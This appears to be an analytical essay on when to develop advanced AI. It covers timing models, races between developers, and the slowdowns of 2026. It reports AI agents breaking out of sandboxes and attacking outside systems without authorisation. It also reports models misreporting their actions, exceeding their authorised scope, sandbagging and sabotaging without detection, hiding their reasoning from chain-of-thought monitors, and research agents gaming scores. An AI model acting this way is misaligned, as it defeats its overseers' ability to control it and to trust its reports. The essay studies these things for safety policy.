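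| Share of safety progress that needs calendar time | Chance of takeover, one year early | Three years early | Five years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23% | 30% | 40% |
| Half | 21.4% | 25% | 28% |
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The three extra percentage points of risk could far exceed the benefit of moving faster. By Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figures, putting the whole world a year ahead avoids about a 0.1 percent chance of other catastrophes. In this example, the lost year cancels that benefit if even 4 percent of safety progress needs calendar time. If the chance of other catastrophes were 1 percent a year, that share would have to be roughly 30 percent to cancel the benefit.

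The harm from losing a year of safety work also depends on how quickly safety improves. If the chance of takeover halves only every 20 years, AI arriving a year early raises that chance by at most 0.7 percentage points. So people who think that alignment research is making no progress have little reason to mind losing a year of it, though they may have a strong reason to oppose building the system at all.

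*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a simple model by Binder (2021) in which the best date is when safety improves at the same proportional rate as other dangers build up. In the example, if all the safety progress needs calendar time, waiting a year beyond the default date raises the chance of avoiding a takeover from 80 to 82.6 percent, a proportional gain of about 3 percent. Waiting that year therefore makes humanity safer overall unless other dangers exceed about 3 percent a year.

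### Learning from the real system

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once the dangerous system exists. Until then, researchers work on theory and weaker models without knowing the final system's design. Afterwards, they can run the system in a confined setting, raise its capabilities slowly while they look for faults, and use it to help with the research. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall".

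*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes a scenario in which safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by 5 percent a year before the AI system exists. Once it exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first three or four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, and 5 percent a year after that. About 16 months of work with the system would therefore cut the risk almost in half, which would have taken more than twelve years at the earlier rate. Bostrom chose these rates as illustrations, and nobody has measured them.

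Developers get this benefit only if they wait before releasing the system and wouldn't have waited otherwise. Suppose a company would build the system on the default date and release it at once, with a risk of 20 percent. If it builds and releases the system a year early, the risk is about 21 percent on Bostrom's rates. If it builds the system a year early but studies it until the default date, the risk falls to about 12 percent. But for a company that would have studied the system for a year anyway, building it early raises the risk slightly, from 11.4 to 12 percent.

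Bostrom therefore favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly, though his calculation includes only the interests of people alive today. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Companies under commercial pressure might move quickly and then not pause.

Researchers may also not know which system they need to make safe. Bostrom grants that AI may arrive through a long series of small advances, with no single launch. Researchers who spend months on one model may find that a stronger one has replaced it and that their lessons don't carry over. For example, a method that detects clumsy lies may miss skilled ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, point out that some faults are so minor in weak models that nobody has written a test for them, but could become dangerous in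 a stronger successor.

A capable model may also recognise when it is being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its developers may learn little from testing it for longer.

Even accurate safety tests don't always lower the risk, because people may respond to good results by launching sooner. When Bostrom adds such tests to his model, the risk at launch falls by as much as 3.6 percentage points in one scenario. In another, the planner launches about two years sooner on average with the tests, and the average risk at launch rises from 15.4 to 16.9 percent.

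### What testing turned up in 2026

Developers can study a dangerous system safely only if it stays contained. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had authorised the attack, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited two signs of growing risk: the attack, and early evidence that the company's Astra model might reach its highest category of danger in cybersecurity.

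Another agent got out in September, reaching a public chatbot from a training run that was supposed to have no internet access. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but that the run continued for about another two and a half hours. Better AI shortens such delays only if developers trust it to stop a run without waiting for them. Otherwise an agent that works ten times as fast can do ten times as much before anyone stops it.

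OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it used the pause to block internet access and to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. In this case stronger AI helped safety directly, within two weeks of the escape. But in a pilot review, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also found weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

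These incidents are good evidence that OpenAI's agents had become able to get past the barriers the company relied on, but weaker evidence that safety is falling further behind. After July, OpenAI began a broad review of what its models had been doing, and it has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. Such a review would turn up more cases even if the agents had behaved no worse than before.

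In another case, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests found more deception than in its predecessor. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes described its actions inaccurately and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than the model before it. Alignment can therefore improve in one version and get worse in the next.

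The fault may have come with a capability OpenAI wanted. Mint reports that the new model was less likely to ease off when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to choose between making it more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. An assistant that keeps trying when it can't open a file may do so even when it lacks permission to open it.

OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, acknowledges that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases. OpenAI did release a cheaper model from the same series, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that this model stays within scope and admits its limitations more reliably than GPT-5.6 Terra.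 This comparison with an older Terra doesn't show whether OpenAI has solved the problem in Astra.

The shelving supports the view that some safety work needs calendar time, because OpenAI had a finished model and still needed longer to make it safe enough. It also shows that a company can take that time when it finds a fault, but not how many faults the tests missed.

### When AI does the safety research

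If AI can do alignment research, much of the progress in safety will come as AI becomes more capable. Chen and colleagues tested whether it can, using ten known faults in AI models, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote the code and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five standard tests, and the agents used the scores to choose what to try next.

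The score measured how much of the gap the method closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. To make cheating harder, Chen and colleagues hid the test questions from the agents and kept one whole test secret. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents' top method beat the untrained model on the secret test for all ten faults. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further checks also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, so some lessons from weaker systems carry over, at least within that size range. But the agents were far from eliminating the faults. In two runs on the fault of agreeing with users' false beliefs, they closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap.

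Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. Their proposals covered seven of the faults. The agents found a method that beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

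Another experiment came closer to the most important case, in which a current model has to align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores two points higher than Sonnet 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training scores 72 percent. The capability gap between the two models is small, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model can align one far more capable than itself.

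Monitors detected cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these cases, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer about a method that broke the rules. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from this cheating. They add that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that agents that did might be harder to catch.

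The study is good evidence that a shortage of human researchers need not delay work on faults that are easy to measure. It doesn't show that safety will keep pace with capability, because the same agents could speed up capability research. Chen and colleagues didn't compare the two, and they worry that alignment may improve more slowly. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each trial took half an hour. But some faults may appear only after a model has worked for days, and researchers may need many such runs to study them.

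Safety research could speed up and still fall behind capability research. Suppose AI makes every easily checked task ten times faster and doesn't affect the rest. If such tasks make up 80 percent of capability research and half of safety research, capability research goes about 3.6 times as fast and safety research only about 1.8 times as fast. These shares are invented, and the result would reverse if safety research had the larger share of easily checked tasks.

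Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more worried about the tasks that are hard to check. They argue that even if AI systems doing alignment research neither sabotage it nor visibly fail to find a solution, they could produce a convincing body of research with mistakes that neither people nor other AI systems notice. For example, somebody has to decide whether passing a certain set of tests is enough to call a model safe, and no benchmark can check that decision. In the earlier example, developers might go ahead believing they had cut the risk from 20 to 10 percent when it was still 20.

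### A safety method that weakens as models improve

Better AI can also make existing safety methods less useful. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that this can work far better than monitoring only a model's actions and answers. It also says researchers worry that new training methods or larger models could make the reasoning less revealing.

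AI models seem to have started becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. It could also sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid secret reasoning inside ordinary text, and stresses that most of these results come from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection.

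By other measures, Astra was safer than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Both findings can be true, because a model may misbehave less often and still be harder to catch when it does. But a low number of flags is weaker evidence of safety when a model is better at avoiding them.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models can do more reasoning without writing it down if they are better at predicting text or have certain designs. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' text can increase a model's control over what it does write. Either ability could make the chain of thought less informative. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through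 their chain of thought as they become more intelligent.

Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, and scores about the same on most alignment tests. He takes the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is falling behind, because he expects alignment to get harder and the tests to get more misleading with each model.

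How hard a model is to monitor depends on its abilities and design, not on when it arrives. But an earlier arrival would leave less time to replace the current monitoring method, for example with a reliable way to read a model's intentions from its internal activity. If the replacement takes five years of research and the current method stops working in four, there will be one year without a working method. If everything except that research happened a year sooner, there would be two.

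### Speeding up safety alone

Supporters of differential development want to shift people and money from dangerous technologies to protective ones. Even if AI arrives sooner, the risk when it arrives need not be higher, as long as safety work speeds up enough to make up for the lost time.

Safety work has a harder time keeping up with a speedup when powerful AI is already close. If powerful AI is ten years away and arrives a year early, researchers have to fit ten years of safety progress into nine, so they need to work about 11 percent faster. If it is three years away and arrives a year early, they have to fit three years into two, so they need to work 50 percent faster. Extra money can help with work that people can do in parallel, but may do little for a long series of experiments that have to be done one after another.

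Safety work and general progress in AI are also hard to separate. Cheaper chips help both laboratories that study deception and those that train larger models. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI systems do what people want, but the method also helped make ChatGPT useful enough to attract many users and a lot of investment. Someone could probably use the agents that Chen and colleagues built to make models more capable, by replacing the safety tests with coding tests.

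Other protective work does little to advance AI. Better locks on a data centre make a model harder to steal without making it more capable. Outside inspectors can find a weakness in a company's monitoring, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI, without helping the company train its next model.

People who expect a safety windfall are in effect claiming that general acceleration can achieve the same result as differential development, because better AI would help safety research more than it would add to the danger. The results from 2026 can't settle this, since none of them measures how fast safety and capability advance on the same scale.

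Developers can also choose how to reach a given capability. Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs its calculations through the same layers several times. This allows more of the reasoning to take place inside the network, where people can't read it. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

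Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought readable. A few days later, Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. The standard Kokotajlo wants might rule out some of the most efficient designs, so a model of a given strength could cost more and arrive later. In return, developers could keep reading its reasoning while they looked for a better method.

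## How competition between developers links speed and risk

A developer that insists on keeping its models' reasoning readable, or on two more months of testing, usually loses time, and its rivals can use that time to overtake it. They may then win most of the customers and investment, and one of their systems may cause the catastrophe that the careful developer hoped to prevent. A company can therefore go as fast as it can even if it believes that everyone should slow down.

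A company that comes first gets most of the benefit, but a catastrophe would harm everyone. Suppose that skipping a safety check raises a company's chance of being first from 50 to 60 percent, but makes its AI one percentage point more likely to cause a catastrophe if it comes first. Being first is worth $1 trillion to the company. A catastrophe would cost the world $1,000 trillion, of which the company's owners and staff would bear 1 percent. On average, skipping the check gains the company $100 billion and the added risk costs it about $60 billion, so it skips the check, even though the same risk costs the world about $6 trillion.

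### Cutting precautions to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no danger). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of disaster.

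Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. *Enmity* measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). Skill varies at random between 0 and a maximum called µ. A team that drops all its precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in skill if µ is 1, but only a fifth of that gap if µ is 5.

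Suppose two teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, that µ and enmity are both 1, and that both teams choose a safety level of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning in its rival's place is worth 0.5 to it, because its AI avoids disaster only half the time, so it gains 0.005. But it already had a 50 percent chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, so it also loses 0.005. The gain and loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to change. If both had started with a higher safety level, each would have gained by lowering it. In general, n teams with enmity e settle at a safety level of µ/(en), or at full safety if that is above 1.

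The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has little hope of winning without taking risks. When everyone knows everyone's skill, the most skilled team always wins, but it can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. If enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead runs a 20 percent chance of disaster, while one that is 0.1 ahead runs a 90 percent chance. Armstrong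 and colleagues note, however, that secrecy makes trust and agreements harder.

More teams can also reduce the danger if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. With µ, the importance of skill, at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1.3 percent with five. It falls because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

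This model does not represent when AI arrives. If a better chip improved every team by the same amount, AI would presumably arrive sooner, but the gaps between the teams would stay the same and so would their precautions. The danger comes from the precautions teams give up to win, so a faster race is more dangerous only if it makes them give up more.

### When extra resources make AI safer

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) includes the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, in its model. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share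 into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward too, but the effect on risk depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Below that size, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI, even allowing for the danger. Above it, a firm expects AGI to hurt it more than help it, but races anyway. A catastrophe would hit the firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win, Dziuda explains in an article by her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026).

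When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer. Suppose a firm spends 70 units on speed and 30 on safety, then receives 20 more. If it puts 5 into speed and 15 into safety, it becomes both faster and more careful. In a crowded market, it might instead put all 20 into speed and shift another 5 from safety to speed. AGI comes sooner in both cases, but the risk falls in the first and rises in the second. A likely reason is that when firms expect AGI to turn out badly, more resources for everyone bring the bad outcome closer, so each firm has less to lose by hurrying.

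If AGI will arrive eventually, the long-term future depends on how dangerous it is when it arrives. Restricting chips in a market below the cutoff could delay AGI but also make it more dangerous, while above the cutoff it would delay AGI and make it safer. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can invest in safety as well as speed.

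Nobody has shown which side of the cutoff the industry is on. At Davos in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well. Their answers are consistent with a race that its leaders expect to end badly, but also with one in which AGI is worth having and would be worth more if it came later.

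Competition doesn't always make firms hurry. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a firm may hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments at no cost to itself. They expect a race to the bottom more often when firms use similar technology, as the leading AI companies largely do.

### Why a worse catastrophe may not stop the race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a very great danger would not make every developer stop if everyone would suffer the catastrophe equally. Suppose the company that goes first has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both companies by an amount D. If there is no catastrophe, it gains 100 and its rival gains nothing. A company expects 80 − 0.2D if it goes first and −0.2D if it lets its rival go first. Going first is better by 80, whatever the value of D.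 Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

The effect depends on the rival going ahead regardless and being equally dangerous. If both companies would hold back and get 0, D matters again, and holding back is better for both whenever D is above 400. A paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), which Tan discusses, also finds that mutual restraint can last once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that this result applies before a race starts, and that once one is under way, each side assumes the other will speed up. He also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race, because the prize for winning will be as large as before. He proposes making developers pay for the harm they cause and making the winner share the prize.

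In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two competing firms can stop developing a dangerous technology when both would like to. If each sees immediately when the other stops, they push the technology only up to a limit. If each finds out after a delay, the first to stop loses ground while its rival continues, and the danger remains. When the delay is long enough, both may keep racing until disaster strikes.

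Better monitoring helps, but it also tempts each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop. In one illustration, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the unit of time is a year, the two can still stop together when news of a stop takes more than about 28 months on average to reach the other firm. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, neither ever stops, because each would rather wait for confirmation. Below 7 months, a firm does better to stop first than to wait. The example assumes extreme danger, so the exact figures mean little, but a modest improvement in monitoring could apparently make matters worse where trust is low.

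### Going fast now to slow down later

Armstrong and colleagues' result about leads suggests that a careful developer could try to get far enough ahead to have time for precautions. Suppose the first dangerous system needs six months of extra safety work. A company with an eight-month lead can do all of it and still release first, but one with a two-month lead has to cut the work short or let someone else go first.

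*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a developer can't treat its rivals' speed as fixed. Suppose a careful company and its rival would both have finished in January 2030. The careful company speeds up by six months, and its rival responds by speeding up by four, which leaves the careful company with a lead of only two months. If it spends that lead on safety, it releases its system in September 2029, four months earlier than if it hadn't sped up.

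That trade could still reduce the risk from its own system. On the illustrative rates in Bostrom's paper on timing, two months with the finished system would cut the risk by about 18 percent, while losing four months of earlier research would raise it by about 2 percent. But the rival's system also arrives four months sooner, without the extra work. The strategy therefore makes the world safer only if the careful company stops to use its lead, and if the work it does in those two months also reduces the danger from the rival. For example, it could publish a safety method that the rival adopts, or persuade a government to act.

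Anthropic describes its strategy as a "race to the top". Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* explains that the company aims to show that responsible practices are possible and use market pressure to spread them, rather than to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic also draws others into the race to superintelligence, and that a company could set the same example from second place.

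There is some evidence that a company will give up part of its lead to hold back a model. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

But in the same February Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. As Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new policy no longer requires a pause if the company lacks a significant lead over a competitor. This follows from the argument about leads, since pausing achieves less when someone else is about to build the same thing. It also means the pledge lapses when a race is closest, which is when Armstrong and colleagues expect developers to take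 the fewest precautions.

### Attempts to slow down in 2026

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, argued that AI progress has to slow enough for safety to keep up. It called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to hosting the evaluators without waiting for other companies to do the same. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down as a whole, and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety.

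Other companies made the same promise to evaluators within days, as we would expect in a race to the top. The promise was also easy to make, since a company can let evaluators in without slowing down.

OpenAI did slow down later that month by pausing training, but the pause lasted only 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). On 29 September, during the pause, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI, and the accord is voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

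Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. It had postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. The company wanted better alignment and protection against model theft. It had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to security, monitoring and similar work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse more reliably. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expects them to make up part of the lost time.

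Outsiders can't confirm much of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and that the company alone will decide when its preparations are good enough. The best evidence for the delay is the prospectus Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public, which mentions a delay of "more than a month". A false statement there could bring legal trouble. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, a rival could learn of the decision within weeks but would have to trust Anthropic about whether the pause was continuing.

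The delay is also small given the company's recent pace. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted Amodei's calls for restraint with METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace was 1.9 times that of a year earlier. If Anthropic kept up that pace for a year but stopped all work for six weeks, it would still make about as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it would have made in 87 weeks at its earlier pace.

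Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. UChicago Harris's account of the race model suggests that rivals should slow down when one firm makes a convincing commitment to do so. These releases don't refute that, because they all came before Amodei's announcement and companies plan releases months ahead. But they show that the field hadn't slowed down by then.

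### A legal speed limit

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that when many developers can build AI, how they build it matters enormously. It rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. But Amodei doesn't think every developer will follow voluntary measures, so he wants Congress to set rules for all frontier developers.

Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models, though it may use the model for safety work immediately. Amodei's main proposal on pace is a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend the wait. This would give people time to study each model before it helped build the next.

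Such a rule would matter more as research sped up. If a company takes six months to develop each new model, a 14-day wait makes the cycle about 8 percent longer and a 90-day wait makes it about 50 percent longer. If AI cut the cycle to a month, the same waits would make it about 47 percent and 300 percent longer. With a 90-day wait, a company that relied on its newest model for research could go through at most four generations a year, however quickly the AI worked, compared with 26 under Anthropic's own 14-day rule. A company could get around the limit by continuing to use its previous model, or by labeling its capabilities research as safety work. Tech Trenches notes that, under the voluntary version, Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

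Within hours of Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by suggesting flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that a few days earlier OpenAI had published how well its models predict text after pretraining, asked other developers to do the same, and suggested using this measure to pace the industry. If developers shared these figures, they could more easily see whether a rival had slowed down. They would also learn how close their rivals were, which in Armstrong and colleagues' model can make a race more dangerous if nobody has agreed to slow down.

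IFP, a think tank, prefers a rule that applies only once AI research is automated enough to cause serious risks. Companies past that threshold would have reasons to move people and chips from the risky research to safety, protecting society, or spreading the benefits of existing AI. This avoids slowing down too early, but someone would have to set the threshold correctly and notice when a company passed it.

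Critics suspect the companies' motives. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argued that established laboratories would end up writing rules that only they could afford to follow, and that Amodei had said nothing about how to control the officials in charge. Bueno de Mesquita offers a more innocent explanation, which is that a firm may want industry-wide rules because they relieve it of the pressure to sacrifice safety. A firm could have both motives. A waiting period for frontier models would at least hurt the leading companies more than those trailing them.

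### How long a company can hold back

OpenAI stopped after an escape that killed nobody, so Tan's prediction that smaller disasters wouldn't slow the race looks too strong for a single company. But much of the harm from that escape fell on OpenAI itself. It had to answer to organisations that its agents had broken into or probed, and it could not safely continue the same training until it had fixed the fault. Anthropic's security work also protects a valuable product from thieves. Tan expects a developer to respond to harms it would bear alone, so these pauses are weak evidence that companies will hold back because of a danger everyone shares.

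They do show that a leading company can stop part of its work for weeks, or delay a release for about four months, without dropping out of the race. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, if one company stopped alone, a rival would overtake it after perhaps a few months, so it would delay the world's most advanced AI by no more than its lead. A longer delay would require its American rivals to stop as well, and a delay of more than a year would probably need China's agreement.

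As of early December, companies had agreed on evaluators and audits but had not stopped together. Anthropic's delay may become a better test than OpenAI's, because no incident forced it. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if the company's security isn't good enough by January. If a rival has pulled ahead by then, the policy Anthropic adopted in February would allow the company to start training anyway.

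## How the date of arrival changes who holds power

If Anthropic starts training a model six weeks late, the same people will still run the industry and the government when the model is ready. A shift of a year or more can change that. Suppose AI systems strong enough to decide a war would arrive in June 2029, and faster development brings them forward to June 2028. Donald Trump's term as US president ends in January 2029, so he would be the first to command the same systems, instead of his successor. A different company might also be in the lead, and a law to govern them might not have passed yet.

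American chip policy shows how much can depend on who is in office. In January 2025, days before Joe Biden left the White House, his administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited sales of AI chips to much of the world. The Trump administration formally withdrew the rule in November 2026, noting that nobody had ever enforced it, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

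A leader affects the distant future only by doing something that later people can't reverse, such as using AI to stay in power permanently. Nobody can tell whether an unknown successor would handle AI better than the present leader, so general arguments about timing rely on trends, such as whether democracies are losing their lead and whether laws are catching up.

### The case for arriving while democracies lead

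*Are short timelines actually bad?* argues that if the boom in language models had come ten years later, China might have been a bigger player, and that coordination between countries is much harder than coordination within one. This is one of the main reasons to want AI sooner, though the author still leaned against speeding it up in 2023.

The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor argue in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) that a later AI takeoff could favor China. The leading AI projects are in the West, and the United States controls the supply of the most advanced chips. With more time, China could learn to make such chips itself, and its companies could overtake their rivals. A late takeoff is also more likely to depend on building chip factories than on improving software, and China may be better at expanding industry quickly.

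MacAskill puts the chance that the United States beats China to human-level AI at 95 percent if AI systems can do all AI research by the end of 2027. His estimate falls to 80 percent for 2035 and 50 percent for 2045. On these figures, bringing AI forward by a year raises the chance that the United States gets there first by about two percentage points if AI would otherwise arrive in the early 2030s, and by about three if it would arrive around 2040. Speeding up AI in ways that also help Chinese companies, such as publishing methods, may not extend the American lead at all.

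Winning might not matter much either. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* describes two ways AI could be an exception. In a fast takeoff, a six-month lead could become overwhelming almost overnight, although the author doubts this will happen while computing power remains the limiting resource. Winning would also matter if somebody learned how to align AI, because we would then want the people who cared about alignment to finish first. Without that knowledge, an American company could still lose control of its system even if it finished first.

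An earlier date may also mean fewer competitors, since fewer countries and companies own enough chips to train a leading model. Fewer people could then build a dangerous system or use one to design a weapon. But wider access could also help governments make better decisions and scientists improve defences against pandemics. Forethought tentatively expects these benefits to outweigh the dangers.

Some also want AI to arrive while people who worry about its risks, many of whom work at or with the leading companies, still have influence over those companies. Forethought expects this influence to shrink as the field grows, and to shrink further if governments take over the projects or China takes the lead. MacAskill and Taylor count themselves among the people who worry about AI's risks, so they may overestimate how much would be lost if that group had less influence.

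### How secure is the American lead?

Amodei estimates that Chinese laboratories are rarely more than a year behind the leading ones. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run them. The best models available to everyone are therefore probably not much further behind. If the gap stays this small, a dangerous capability could reach most of the world within a year or so, whether it first appears in 2028 or 2038.

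China has stayed this close despite American limits on its access to advanced chips since October 2022. It can get around the limits by renting chips in other countries. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that renting could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says he has found that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies are not allowed to sell to China. If he is right, the controls have not kept these chips from Chinese developers, but those developers still depend on American technology.

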